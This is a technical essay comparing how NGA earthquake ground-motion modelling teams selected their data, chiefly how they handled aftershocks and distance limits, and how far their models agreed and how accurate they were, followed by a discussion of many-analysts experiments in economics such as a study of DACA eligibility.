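The distance limits explain much of this. Boore and Atkinson's 33 recordings of the Nenana Mountain earthquake come from 105 to 280 km away, and the other two teams stopped at 200 km. Abrahamson and Silva stopped at 100 km outside the western United States because they wanted a model for California. They expected shaking to be similar around the world at shorter distances, but to vary with the Earth's crust farther out.

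### Aftershocks as an exclusion choice

Boore and Atkinson left out aftershocks because they were concerned that shaking varies with period differently in aftershocks than in mainshocks. This exclusion removed more data than any of their others, and they report that it "cut the data set almost in half".

Abrahamson and Silva kept aftershocks and added a term to the equation that raises or lowers the predicted shaking for aftershocks only, by an amount that can differ between periods. Both approaches can therefore aim to predict the same quantity, the shaking in a mainshock. Keeping the aftershocks provides more data on matters such as how soft soil changes shaking, but it is safe only if the equation accounts for every way in which aftershocks differ from mainshocks. The added term does not account for shaking that fades with distance at a different rate, for example.

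Idriss kept aftershocks in the data but gave them no separate term in the model. Kaklamanos and Baise point out that an aftershock tends to shake the ground less than a mainshock of the same magnitude, so a model that treats them as equivalent is more likely to underpredict mainshocks. Idriss's model in effect estimates the shaking from a mixture of mainshocks and aftershocks.

The teams that left out aftershocks also had to decide which earthquakes were aftershocks, because the database did not identify them. Abrahamson and Silva classified a magnitude 5.3 earthquake at Whittier Narrows, near Los Angeles, as an aftershock. Campbell and Bozorgnia kept it, although they had a rule against aftershocks. Abrahamson and Silva also classified six earthquakes from a 1980 series at Mammoth Lakes, California, as a "swarm" and treated them like mainshocks, while the other two teams kept only the first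 of the six.

The most important borderline case is the magnitude 7.1 Düzce earthquake, which struck Turkey in November 1999, about three months after the magnitude 7.5 Kocaeli earthquake. Abrahamson and Silva classified it as an aftershock because it came soon after Kocaeli and its rupture overlapped part of the earlier one. But they acknowledge that it could also be called a separate, triggered mainshock, since most of its rupture was on a neighbouring segment of the fault. The Boore and Atkinson team and the Campbell and Bozorgnia team both excluded aftershocks but kept Düzce, so they evidently considered it a mainshock.

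The label matters because shaking in the Düzce earthquake was weaker than average for a mainshock. Abrahamson and Silva note that reclassifying it as a mainshock would lower their median for mainshocks and increase the scatter between earthquakes. Their data contain only 11 other earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more, all of them mainshocks. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose these 11 differ from the model's prediction by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.30 in natural log units, and a twelfth is 0.60 below it. Adding the twelfth by relabelling it lowers the average by 0.05, which reduces the predicted shaking by about 5%, and raises the standard deviation slightly, to 0.33.

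### Keeping data but limiting their influence

In Abrahamson and Silva's data, shaking from four of the five large Chi-Chi aftershocks faded with distance much faster than shaking from the other earthquakes. These four aftershocks supplied 745 recordings, 27% of the total, so they could have strongly affected the model's predictions at distant sites.

Abrahamson and Silva kept the recordings from these four aftershocks but estimated a separate rate for them at which the logarithm of shaking changes with the logarithm of distance. This prevented the recordings from affecting the general rate. The team wanted to keep them because they still provided information on the effect of soil and on the scatter within an earthquake.

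In an invented example, the rate is −1.5 for the four aftershocks and −1 for everything else, and both groups cover the same distances. If every recording had equal weight, a single rate fitted to all the data would be about −1.14. Between 10 and 100 km, shaking falls to a tenth of its value with a rate of −1 but to about 7% with −1.14, so the single rate would make a prediction at 100 km more than a quarter too low relative to one at 10 km.

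The separate rate effectively excludes these data from only one part of the model. A summary that records only whether each team kept its aftershocks would not show this exclusion.

### Recordings that nobody had

Some data were missing from the database itself because many older instruments started recording only when shaking exceeded a set level. Far from an earthquake, only the stations where shaking happened to be strong produced recordings. Boore and Atkinson explain that a model fitted to such data will predict shaking that fades too slowly with distance.

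The effect can be large. Suppose the true median shaking at some distance equals the level that triggers the instruments, and the scatter has a standard deviation of 0.6 in natural log units. Half the stations then record nothing. The average logarithm of the remaining recordings is 0.48 too high, which makes the shaking look 1.6 times as strong as it typically was.

In their 1997 model, Boore and his colleagues avoided this problem by dropping all data for an earthquake beyond the nearest working station that had not started recording. The new database lacked the information needed to apply that rule. Chiou and Youngs dealt with the bias by using only recordings within 70 km and relied on assumptions to extend their model to greater distances. Boore and Atkinson kept distant recordings and accepted that, for small earthquakes at long periods, their predicted shaking probably decreases too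 slowly with distance. Excluding the distant recordings removes biased data but leaves no data to check the assumptions against. Comparing the teams' results cannot show which choice was more accurate, because the database lacks the missing recordings.

### How far apart the models were

Abrahamson, Atkinson and colleagues (2008), in *Comparisons of the NGA ground-motion relations*, brought together developers from all five teams to compare the finished models. They found these differences between the medians:

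| Conditions | Medians within a factor of |
|---|---|
| Strike-slip earthquakes of magnitude 6 to 7, closer than 100 km | 1.5 |
| Magnitude 5 or 8, ruptures that do not reach the surface, or distances beyond 100 km | 2 |
| Magnitude 7 strike-slip earthquakes, soil sites, long periods | 3 |

A factor of 1.5 means that if the lowest model predicts peak shaking of 0.20 g (a fifth of the acceleration of gravity), the highest predicts no more than 0.30 g. Whether this is good agreement depends on the use. The difference is smaller than the variation between individual recordings, which scatter in both directions. But a model that underestimates shaking does so at every site with the same conditions.

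The estimates of scatter also differed. The five standard deviations were similar for earthquakes between magnitude 6.5 and 7.5 on rock, and on soil beyond 50 km. They differed by up to 0.2 natural log units for moderate earthquakes, and for large ones at short distances. This matters most to engineers who plan for unusually strong shaking. If two models have the same median but their standard deviations differ by 0.2, their predictions differ by a factor of 1.2 at one standard deviation above the median and by a factor of 1.8 at three.

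The teams worked separately but discussed their models with one another throughout the project, as Power and colleagues note. These figures may therefore not indicate how far fully isolated teams would have diverged.

### How much of the spread came from the exclusions

Abrahamson and colleagues name the treatment of aftershocks as a key difference between the datasets but do not say how much of the spread it caused. The models also differ in their equations and predictors, so one has to look at each part of the spread separately.

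The largest differences, at soil sites, have a clear cause in the equations. Abrahamson and colleagues attribute the increase to a factor of 3 to differences in how the models treat the depth of soil and sediment. In Campbell and Bozorgnia's model, at a period of 3 seconds, the logarithm of shaking changes by

$$
\begin{cases}
0.3\,(Z-1) & \text{if } Z<1,\\
0 & \text{if } 1\le Z\le 3,\\
2.11\,e^{-0.75}\left(1-e^{-0.25(Z-3)}\right) & \text{if } Z>3,
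\end{cases}
$$

where $Z$ is the depth in kilometres at which shear waves reach 2.5 km per second. This multiplies shaking by 0.74 where the depth is zero and by 2.3 where it is 10 km, so the two sites differ by a factor of about 3. Boore and Atkinson's model has no such term and gives both sites the same prediction if their $V_{S30}$ is the same. Even if both teams had used exactly the same recordings, this disagreement would largely remain. It should be smaller at sites of typical depth, because, as Boore notes, soft sites tend to have deep sediment, and a model without a depth term can therefore capture part of its effect through $V_{S30}$.

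Two of the teams also differed in how they treated ruptures that stay below the surface. Boore and Atkinson left out the depth of the rupture because they found no clear sign that including it would improve their predictions on average. Abrahamson and Silva included it and found that it can change the median by up to a factor of 2 at short periods. The two teams measure distance differently too. A site directly above a vertical rupture whose top is 8 km down is 8 km away by Abrahamson and Silva's main measure and 0 km away by Boore and Atkinson's.

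At magnitude 8, the models disagree mainly because there are hardly any data. The largest earthquake in all three published lists is the magnitude 7.9 Denali earthquake in Alaska. In Boore and Atkinson's data, shaking near the fault appeared to weaken as magnitude increased beyond a certain point, for most periods up to 1 second. With so few large earthquakes, they did not trust this result and made their equation level off instead. A team that trusted the data more would have predicted weaker shaking.

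Exclusions are a more plausible explanation at magnitude 5. Abrahamson and Silva used 46 earthquakes below magnitude 5.5, while Boore and Atkinson used 12, as did Campbell and Bozorgnia. Most of the additional earthquakes were aftershocks. The teams thus had very different evidence on small earthquakes, but this does not prove that the evidence caused the difference in their predictions.

Abrahamson and colleagues again attribute the differences in the scatter to the equations. Some teams let the standard deviation depend on magnitude and others did not. The teams also differed in how they treated soft soil, which responds less than proportionally to very strong shaking.

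Kaklamanos and Baise came closer to isolating the effect of aftershocks by testing the published models on common sets of recordings from the database. Their measure of accuracy was

$$E = 100\% \times \left(1 - \frac{\sum (Y - \hat{Y})^2}{\sum (Y - \bar{Y})^2}\right),$$

where $Y$ is the recorded shaking, $\hat{Y}$ the prediction and $\bar{Y}$ the average of all the recorded values. A perfect model scores 100%, and one that does no better than always predicting the average scores 0.

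| Model | Aftershocks in the team's data | Score on mainshocks | Score on aftershocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrahamson and Silva | Yes | 54.8% | 47.9% |
| Boore and Atkinson | No | 58.1% | 47.6% |
| Campbell and Bozorgnia | No | 59.3% | 41.2% |
| Chiou and Youngs | Yes | 42.7% | 43.1% |

The two teams that left out aftershocks did best on mainshocks. Kaklamanos and Baise suggest that the others may have fitted their models too closely to the Chi-Chi sequence, and they recommend leaving aftershocks out. The evidence for this is weak, because the two leading models are also simpler and were fitted to data that resembled the mainshock test more closely. Chiou and Youngs had used no recordings beyond 70 km, which could explain some of their low score. If leaving out aftershocks made a large difference, models fitted without them should also be clearly worse at predicting aftershocks, but Boore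 and Atkinson's model was almost level with the best one on that test. The measure is also biased, because it uses the shaking rather than its logarithm, so it depends heavily on how well a model predicts the few strongest recordings.

Neither comparison refitted the equations to the same recordings, so the effects of selection and method have not been separated. The published lists would allow such a refit for at least three of the teams. Those three teams have 50 earthquakes in common, although Abrahamson and Silva label one of these, Düzce, as an aftershock.

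## What later earthquake projects show about agreement and accuracy

The Pacific Earthquake Engineering Research Center repeated the project with a much larger database and published the new models in 2014. The same five teams took part, two of them with new members. If they had disagreed in 2008 mainly because data were scarce, their new models should have agreed more closely.

### Six times as many recordings

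The second database contained 21,336 recordings from 600 earthquakes, about six times as many recordings as the first, according to *Comparison of NGA-West2 GMPEs* (Gregor, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2014). Each team again chose its own data. A team only had to document its criteria, according to *NGA-West2 Research Project* (Bozorgnia, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2014). Four teams each used more than 12,000 recordings from more than 300 earthquakes. Idriss, who set a higher minimum magnitude, used more than 7,000 recordings from 160 earthquakes.

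The database grew unevenly. About half of the recordings (10,706) came from earthquakes of magnitude 3 to 4.5, which the organisers wanted because the 2008 models generally predicted too much shaking for small earthquakes. The largest magnitude was still 7.9, now represented by the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China as well as Denali. The organisers also reprocessed the old recordings, which raised the number usable at a period of 10 seconds from 603 to 1,527.

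### One definition of an aftershock, several ways to use it

In the first round, each team decided for itself which earthquakes were aftershocks. *New Earthquake Classification Scheme for Mainshocks and Aftershocks* (Wooddell and Abrahamson, 2012) proposed a common rule for the second round.

Earlier studies had found that aftershocks shake the ground about 20% to 40% less than mainshocks at short periods. Wooddell and Abrahamson suspected that this happens only when an aftershock breaks the same part of the fault again, because it then releases less stress. The February 2011 Christchurch earthquake, for example, was related to the September 2010 Darfield earthquake but broke a separate fault, and its peak shaking looked more like a mainshock's.

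Under their rule, an earthquake is *Class 2* if it follows a larger earthquake within a time window that depends on the larger one's magnitude, and if the centre of its rupture, seen from above, lies within a set distance of the area over the larger earthquake's rupture. All other earthquakes are *Class 1*. An older method measured the distance from the larger earthquake's epicentre, the point above where the rupture starts, which works badly for long ruptures. The Wenchuan rupture was about 300 km long, but the older method searched only about 90 km from the epicentre and found 39 of the 65 aftershocks.

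The rule still needs a distance limit, and there is no obvious natural one. In preliminary data, aftershocks within about 5 km of the first rupture produced weaker shaking on average, and those farther away produced about normal shaking. Wooddell and Abrahamson proposed applying the full reduction up to 5 km and tapering it to zero at 15 km.

The teams chose other limits. Boore's team and Campbell and Bozorgnia used 10 km, while Chiou and Youngs used 20 km, so an earthquake 12 km from a mainshock's rupture could be Class 1 for two teams and Class 2 for a third. The teams also disagreed about whether the classes mattered. Boore's team saw no difference in shaking between the two and kept both, although Boore and Atkinson had excluded almost half their data in 2008 to avoid aftershocks. Abrahamson's team gave Class 2 earthquakes a separate term and left out only those in the Wenchuan sequence,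 whose shaking varied differently with period. Idriss considered all Class 2 earthquakes for his dataset.

The teams therefore still made different selections, even though they shared a definition. The shared definition made those selections easier to reproduce, because anyone with the database can apply a 10 km limit, whereas in 2008 a label such as the one on the Düzce earthquake depended on a team's judgement.

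### Where the spread narrowed

Gregor and colleagues found that the 2014 medians generally lay within a factor of 1.5 to 2 of one another for magnitudes 5 to 7 at distances of 10 to 100 km. For the largest earthquakes, the factor rose to between 2 and 3 at sites closer than 10 km or beyond 100 to 200 km. These ranges cover a different mix of conditions from the 2008 figures, so the two sets can be compared in only a few cases.

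| Conditions | 2008 medians within a factor of | 2014 medians within a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Strike-slip, magnitude 6 to 7, closer than 100 km | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Magnitude 5 | 2 | 1.5 (strike-slip) |
| Magnitude 8 | 2 | 2 or more at some distances |
| Sites directly above a sloping fault | About 2 | About 2 |

The models appear to have moved closer together only at magnitude 5, near where the organisers had added most of the data. At magnitude 8, where they had added very little, the models were no closer than before. This pattern would fit a lack of data causing much of the spread, but the evidence is rough. The factors are rounded, which would hide a small improvement, and the teams changed their equations at the same time. Boore's team, for instance, added a term for sediment depth, which removed one of the differences behind the factor of 3 on soft soil in 2008.

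The estimates of scatter mostly went up. When a critic, Praveen Malhotra, asked why more complex equations were needed if they did not increase certainty, Bozorgnia, Abrahamson and colleagues replied that the effect of the larger dataset had outweighed that of the better equations. The new data came from more varied places. Adding data also does not reduce scatter the way it reduces the error of an average. If independent recordings scatter with a standard deviation of 0.6, their average has a standard error of 0.06 with 100 recordings and 0.006 with 10,000, but the next recording is equally hard to predict in both cases.

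### Five teams with less contact

Teams in Europe did a similar exercise at about the same time. *Comparisons among the five ground-motion models developed using RESORCE* (Douglas, Akkar and colleagues, 2014) describes five models for Europe and the Middle East, developed by teams under Akkar, Bindi, Bora, Derras and Hermkes. The teams shared a database, RESORCE, which held 5,882 recordings. They worked faster than the American teams, had limited contact with one another and did not agree in advance on the range their models had to cover.

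Each of the five teams kept only 14% to 21% of the recordings. All five dropped sites without a measured $V_{S30}$ (the speed of shear waves in the top 30 m), whereas the American teams of 2008 had accepted estimates for most of their stations. All five also dropped earthquakes whose type of faulting was unknown, but their other rules differed.

| Team | Recordings | Earthquakes | Distance limit of the data | Some of the team's other exclusions |
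|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akkar | 1,041 | 221 | 200 km | Earthquakes with one recording, or fewer than three below magnitude 5; depths over 30 km |
| Bindi | 1,224 | 225 | 300 km | Earthquakes with one recording; depths over 35 km |
| Bora | 1,232 | 369 | 200 km | Poor-quality recordings |
| Derras | 1,088 | 320 | 547 km | Depths over 25 km |
| Hermkes | 835 | 279 | 200 km | Recordings not usable up to a period of 4 seconds |

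None of the teams excluded aftershocks. Douglas and colleagues explain that there is considerable doubt about which European earthquakes are aftershocks, and that Bindi's team found little difference between its model's errors for aftershocks and for other earthquakes.

The medians often differed by a factor of two, except near magnitude 6, where there were the most data. Douglas and colleagues attribute the differences to both data selection and method. The differences can't come from some models including an extra predictor, such as sediment depth, because all five used the same four (magnitude, distance, type of faulting and $V_{S30}$).

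Method may have mattered more than the choice of data. Akkar's and Bindi's teams excluded different data, but both used standard regression, and their predictions were similar except at magnitude 8 and close to large earthquakes. The models that did not assume a fixed equation varied much more. One of these, by Derras's team, predicted stronger shaking from normal faults (where one side drops away from the other) than from reverse faults, which is the opposite of the usual pattern. Only 93 of its 1,088 recordings came from reverse faults, and Douglas and colleagues advise against using that part of the model.

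The European models may have differed more partly because the teams talked less, but the teams also had fewer recordings per earthquake. They had roughly three to five, compared with 13 to 27 for the American teams of 2008, so they knew less about how earthquakes differ from one another.

### Agreement where there are hardly any data

The American centre also ran a project on subduction zones, where one tectonic plate slides beneath another. Earthquakes there can occur at the boundary between the plates (*interface* earthquakes) or inside the descending plate (*slab* earthquakes). *Comparisons of the NGA-Subduction ground motion models* (Gregor, Addo and colleagues, 2022) compares the four models the project produced.

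The teams used only about 10% of this database. They dropped recordings that lacked information or were of poor quality, and earthquakes that were anomalous or belonged to neither type. One team used only Japanese data and kept even less. The project also used Class 1 and Class 2 earthquakes, and again let each team choose the distance limit. Wooddell and Abrahamson, in *New Earthquake Classification for the NGA-Subduction Project*, report that with a limit of 40 km, Class 2 earthquakes produced shaking only about 10% weaker than Class 1 earthquakes. The wider limit may have diluted the difference by including more earthquakes that broke fresh parts of the fault.

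For a magnitude 7 slab earthquake, the three models with worldwide data differed by 50% or less at both 75 and 200 km. For a magnitude 8 interface earthquake, they differed by a factor of about 2. Across all the cases compared, the difference was generally no more than a factor of 2 to 3.

For a magnitude 9 interface earthquake, the three teams' models for Cascadia, the subduction zone off the Pacific Northwest of North America, agreed better than their worldwide models. Local recordings of such an earthquake cannot be the reason, because instruments have never recorded a magnitude 9 earthquake there, and the teams had very few recordings of any interface earthquakes in the region. Two of the teams also estimated the uncertainty of their own predictions for sites 75 km from such an earthquake, and both got roughly 50%.

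### Tests on recordings the teams had not used

Testing the accuracy of models requires recordings that were not used to develop them. Kaklamanos and Baise attempted such a test with the 2008 models. They started with the first database and removed recordings that fell outside the models' range, were made inside structures, or lacked essential information such as the position of the rupture. They split the rest into mainshocks and aftershocks, then divided both groups by type of ground and the mainshocks also by distance.

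The aftershocks were a blind test for Boore and Atkinson and for Campbell and Bozorgnia, because neither team had used any of them to fit its model. Boore and Atkinson's model almost matched the best overall score and was the most accurate of the five on rock, ahead of three models whose developers had used aftershocks. However, 97% of the aftershock recordings in the test came from the Chi-Chi sequence in Taiwan, a region that was not new to either model because both teams had used hundreds of recordings of the Chi-Chi mainshock.

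Kaklamanos and Baise also tested the models on two Californian earthquakes that none of the teams had included in their regression data. The magnitude 6.5 San Simeon earthquake of 2003 provided only eight usable recordings. The magnitude 6.0 Parkfield earthquake of 2004 provided 85, 58 of them from within 10 km of the rupture. A perfect prediction would again score 100%.

| Model | Parkfield, all | Parkfield, within 10 km | Parkfield, 10 to 100 km | San Simeon |
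|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrahamson and Silva | 38.1% | 23.0% | 65.0% | 66.2% |
| Boore and Atkinson | 36.9% | 20.7% | 70.5% | 67.0% |
| Campbell and Bozorgnia | 42.0% | 26.7% | 74.9% | 66.2% |
| Chiou and Youngs | 25.8% | 5.2% | 75.9% | 70.3% |

These results do not support a general rule against using aftershocks. The two models fitted without them performed best on mainshocks from the old database but showed no consistent advantage on the new earthquakes. Chiou and Youngs's model, which was fitted with aftershocks, performed best at San Simeon and worst at Parkfield.

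There is better evidence that excluding distant recordings mattered. Chiou and Youngs had used no recordings from beyond 70 km, and outside the western United States, Abrahamson and Silva had used none from beyond 100 km. On mainshock recordings from 100 to 200 km in the old database, Chiou and Youngs's model scored 3.5% and Abrahamson and Silva's −6.5%, while Boore and Atkinson's scored 15.3% and Campbell and Bozorgnia's 23.8%. The comparison favours the two higher-scoring teams, because they had probably fitted their models to many of the same recordings. The 70 km limit also does not obviously explain why Chiou and Youngs also did worst within 10 km, where they had excluded no recordings because of distance.

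The overall Parkfield scores depend heavily on which recordings were available. The Chiou and Youngs model had the best score of the four at 10 to 100 km but the worst overall, because two thirds of the recordings came from closer than 10 km. A test with more distant stations could have reversed the ranking without any change to the models.

The new models beat their 1997 predecessors by about 17 points on average at San Simeon, but at Parkfield the 1997 model by Boore and colleagues scored 41.1%, higher than three of the four new models.

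Parkfield also shows that models can agree without being accurate. The 2008 medians for this kind of earthquake were within a factor of 1.5 of one another, yet none of the four models scored above 27% near the rupture. Shaking there varied greatly from place to place. A model that predicts the same shaking for every site with the same distance and ground conditions cannot reproduce that variation, so even a perfect median would have scored well below 100%.

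### Errors that the teams share

In the clearest case of a shared error, the first-round models predicted too much shaking in small to moderate earthquakes. Members of four of the five teams published work showing this after 2008, and the organisers added small earthquakes to the second database as a result. Because the models erred in the same direction, comparing them with one another could not have revealed the problem. Extrapolation caused part of the error, since some of these earthquakes were below magnitude 5, the lower limit in the ground rules. Four of the five teams changed their equations in the second round to correct the error.

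The common database is an obvious source of shared errors. Kaklamanos and Baise compared $V_{S30}$ estimates from geological maps with measurements at 313 Californian sites. The estimates scored only 52.9% on the same scale as the models, and the database used estimates of this kind for many of its stations.

Teams can also share assumptions that do not come from the database. There are too few recordings to show in detail how shaking differs on the two sides of a sloping fault. In the second round, two teams therefore started with the same model, based on computer simulations, and adjusted it to the data. In the subduction project, two teams used the same pair of studies to set the magnitude above which shaking grows more slowly. An error in those studies would affect both teams' models in the same way.

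A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose $n$ models each have an error with standard deviation $u$, and the errors of any two have correlation $r$. The expected variance of the models around their own average, and the variance of that average's error, are

$$s^2_{\text{spread}} = u^2(1-r), \qquad s^2_{\text{average}} = u^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}.$$

With five models, $u = 0.3$ natural log units and $r = 0.8$ (invented values), the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.13 and their average has a typical error of 0.27. Someone who assumed the models were independent would divide 0.13 by the square root of 5 and expect the average to be off by about 0.06, or 6%, when a typical error is closer to 30%. The value of $r$ can't be estimated from the models' predictions alone, because an error common to all of them cancels out of every difference between predictions.

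Bozorgnia and colleagues write that the teams' interaction greatly improved the database and the results, but that the models may also have ended up closer together than if the teams had worked separately. Both effects are plausible. When two teams resolve a discrepancy by discussing it, the spread between their models shrinks whether one team found a mistake or gave up a reasonable alternative.

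### Adding uncertainty and weighting models

The second-round developers therefore recommended that users add a minimum amount of uncertainty to each model's median. Al Atik and Youngs (2014) worked out how to do this in *Epistemic uncertainty for NGA-West2 models*. (Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, as opposed to the natural scatter of recordings.)

They began with statistical estimates of the uncertainty in each fitted median, which describe how far it might move with a different sample of data. From these they derived an added uncertainty that depends on magnitude, type of faulting and period, but not on distance. They then replaced each median with a middle, a higher and a lower version, weighted to approximate a normal distribution.

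Suppose the added standard deviation is 0.2 natural log units (again an invented value). One suitable choice places the outer versions 1.645 standard deviations from the middle and weights the three versions 18.5%, 63% and 18.5%, which preserves the standard deviation. This makes the outer versions 1.39 and 0.72 times the original median. If recordings scatter with a standard deviation of 0.6 in the same units, the chance of shaking exceeding three times the original median is 10.0% in the high version, 3.4% in the middle one and 0.9% in the low one. The weighted average is 4.1%, so allowing for uncertainty about the median raises the estimated chance of very strong shaking above the middle version's 3.4%.

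Like other standard errors, this kind of estimate leaves out the effect of the team's own choices, and it cannot show whether all the teams made the same mistake, so it makes sense to treat the result as a minimum.

Hazard maps deal with the remaining disagreement by using several models at once. The map-makers give each model a weight and calculate

$$\lambda(y) = \sum_i w_i\,\lambda_i(y),$$

where $\lambda_i(y)$ is how often per year shaking should exceed the level $y$ according to model $i$, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. The US Geological Survey combined the five second-round models in this way for its 2014 national maps. For the 2008 maps, it had already added extra versions of the first-round models at some magnitudes and distances, because it judged that the models alone did not cover the full uncertainty.

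For this purpose, a wide spread can be useful. Douglas and colleagues suggest that their five European models, which use varied methods, may represent the range of defensible interpretations better than a more uniform set would. If the teams had settled on one approach, the map-makers would have had less information about how uncertain the predictions were.

The choice of model can make a large practical difference, which the results from any one model don't reveal. Gregor and colleagues calculated the hazard at Seattle and Centralia, Washington, with each of the three Cascadia models and compared the results with those from a widely used older model. Two of the new models gave expected shaking up to 20% lower than the older model did. The third gave values up to 50% higher at a period of 0.2 seconds and up to 30% lower at 5 seconds.

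However, the weights are judgements, and a spread may be wide simply because it includes a poor model, such as the one that reversed the effect of the type of faulting. Weighting also cannot correct an error that every model shares. The 2008 models, for example, all predicted too much shaking for small earthquakes.

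## Experiments in which many teams analyse the same data

No published comparison of the earthquake models refitted them to a single selection of recordings, so it is unclear how much of the spread between the models came from the recordings each team excluded. The two surgical papers on retrieval bags differ in several choices at once, so the effect of each choice is also unclear. An experiment can separate these effects if the organisers give many teams the same task and then repeat it, removing one kind of choice each time.

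*The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein and Portner, 2025) reports an experiment in which 146 teams, each led by one researcher, analysed the same data. Agreeing on a research design did not bring the teams' estimates closer together, largely because many teams did not apply the agreed definitions exactly. The estimates did move closer when the organisers prepared the data for everyone, but this could be due to chance.

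### Earlier studies with few shared rules

In 2018, Silberzahn and colleagues published a study in which 29 teams used the same data on football matches to test whether referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Counting significant results can exaggerate disagreement. If two teams both estimate an effect of 3 points, with standard errors of 1.4 and 1.8, only the first team's result is significant at the usual threshold.

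Breznau and colleagues gave 73 teams the same data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' estimates varied widely. The organisers recorded each team's decisions and the researchers' backgrounds and beliefs, but these explained less than 5% of the variation.

Schweinsberg and colleagues (2021) left even more choices to their analysts, who tested whether scientists' gender and professional status affect how much they speak in group discussions. Each analyst decided how to measure these variables, and some reported significant effects in opposite directions. The choice of measure can also change the sample without any deliberate exclusion, because an analyst who measures status by citations has to drop everyone with no citation record.

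In all these studies, many choices varied at once. The organisers could measure the total spread of results and look for patterns afterwards, but they could not remove one choice and see how the spread changed.

### One task under three sets of rules

Huntington-Klein and Portner asked teams to estimate how much eligibility for Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) changed the chance that a Mexican-born person of Mexican ethnicity worked full-time (at least 35 hours a week) in 2013 to 2016. DACA, a US programme that began in 2012, allows some undocumented immigrants who arrived as children to work legally for two years at a time.

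The data came from the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey of US residents, for 2006 to 2016. The survey does not record who enrolled in DACA, so each team had to work out who was eligible from other answers. To qualify, a person had to

- have arrived in the United States before turning 16,
- be under 31 on 15 June 2012,
- have lived in the country continuously since June 2007,
- have neither citizenship nor legal residency, and
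- have finished high school or be a military veteran.

In the *free stage*, the teams had these criteria (except the one on education, which the organisers left out by mistake) and could otherwise analyse the data as they liked. In the *shared-design stage*, the organisers said exactly whom to compare. The treated group consisted of eligible people aged 26 to 30 in June 2012. The comparison group consisted of people aged 31 to 35 who would have been eligible if they had been younger. Each team had to estimate

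$$\text{effect} = (T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}),$$

where $T$ and $C$ are the shares of the treated and comparison groups in full-time work before and after DACA began. If the share rose from 60% to 66% in the treated group and from 64% to 67% in the comparison group (invented numbers), the estimated effect would be 3 percentage points. The subtraction removes changes that affected both groups, such as an improving economy.

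In the *clean-data stage*, the design stayed the same but the organisers supplied a finished dataset. They had selected the people, marked who was treated, dealt with missing values and simplified variables such as education. They had also dropped the 2012 data, because the survey does not show whether someone answered before or after the programme started that year. They told the teams not to exclude anybody else.

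The organisers recruited people who had produced applied research in microeconomics, and 87% of those who finished had a PhD. They paid $2,000 to everyone who completed all three stages. They later removed one participant who had misunderstood the task, leaving 145 sets of results. The paper appeared as a working paper in February 2025, and EconPapers, a catalogue of economics research, still listed it as one in July 2026.

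### How far apart the estimates were

The main results give more weight to estimates with smaller standard errors. All effects in the table are in percentage points.

| | Free stage | Shared-design stage | Clean-data stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interquartile range of effects, weighted | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Interquartile range of effects, unweighted | 3.7 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Median effect, unweighted | 3.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
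| Lowest and highest effect | −4.9 and 66 | −39 and 85 | −81 and 65 |
| Median standard error | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Share of teams with a significant effect | 78% | 60% | 64% |
| Interquartile range of sample sizes | 295,187 | 29,144 | 3 |

In the free stage, when teams could choose whom to include, sample sizes ranged from 681 people to about 29.5 million, because some teams used nearly the whole survey as a comparison group. Very different samples do not necessarily lead to very different answers, as the middle half of the unweighted estimates still lay between 1.4 and 5.1 points.

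The fall in the interquartile range from 4.0 to 2.4 points in the last stage is the main evidence that data preparation matters. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because none of the statistical tests that the organisers had planned in advance found a significant change in the variance of the estimates. The unweighted standard deviation rose slightly, from 9.5 points in the free stage to 10.0 in the shared-design stage and 10.1 in the clean-data stage, but a few extreme results dominate it. One of these, an effect of −81 points, is hardly believable and may come from a mistake or from a figure on another scale, such as the raw coefficient of a logistic regression. The interquartile range is therefore a better guide to how far apart typical teams' estimates were.

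The weighting makes only a modest difference. Auspurg and Brüderl, two critics of many-analysts studies, had suggested it because an estimate from a very noisy method should count less than a precise one. But a small standard error can also mean that a team has understated its uncertainty. Standard errors are often too small without the usual adjustments, and in 22% of the submissions the team made none of them.

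A reader who relied on one team's standard error would have badly underestimated how much the answer depended on the team. In a bell-shaped distribution, the interquartile range is about 1.35 times the standard deviation, so a range of 3.1 points corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.3. This is more than three times the median standard error in the free stage.

In the clean-data stage, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of 1.8 points, about equal to the median standard error. The ratio of the two improved partly because the teams agreed more closely and partly because the standard errors more than doubled as the samples shrank. For this reason, Huntington-Klein and Portner warn against reading too much into such ratios.

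### Why a shared design did not narrow the spread

Sample sizes differed widely in the shared-design stage, although every team that followed the instructions should have selected the same people. The middle half of the samples ranged from 18,981 to 48,125 people, and one team used 12.6 million. The organisers read each team's code to find out how it had defined the treated group.

| Condition for the treated group | Teams that applied it as written | A common departure |
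|---|---|---|
| Mexican ethnicity | 113 of 144 | No condition on ethnicity (17 teams) |
| Born in Mexico | 116 of 145 | No condition on birthplace (23) |
| Not a citizen | 118 of 145 | No condition on citizenship (9) |
| Arrived before turning 16 | 111 of 145 | Included people who arrived at 16 (21) |
| Age on 15 June 2012 | 118 of 145 | Used the year of birth but not the quarter (24) |
| High school or veteran | 108 of 145 | No condition on education or service (11) |

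About three quarters or more of the teams applied each condition correctly, but far fewer applied all of them. If 80% of teams apply each of six conditions correctly and mistakes on different conditions are unrelated, only $0.8^6$, or 26%, will apply all six correctly. The actual share was similar, at 20% to 25% according to the paper's text, or 32% (47 of 145 teams) when the figures in its breakdown by research field are added up.

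Some departures were mistakes. Four teams selected high school graduates and non-veterans, probably because they misread the survey's codes, in which 1 means "not a veteran" and 2 means "veteran". Others involved some judgement. People who became citizens after 2012 had been eligible at first, and Huntington-Klein and Portner accept that a team could justify including them.

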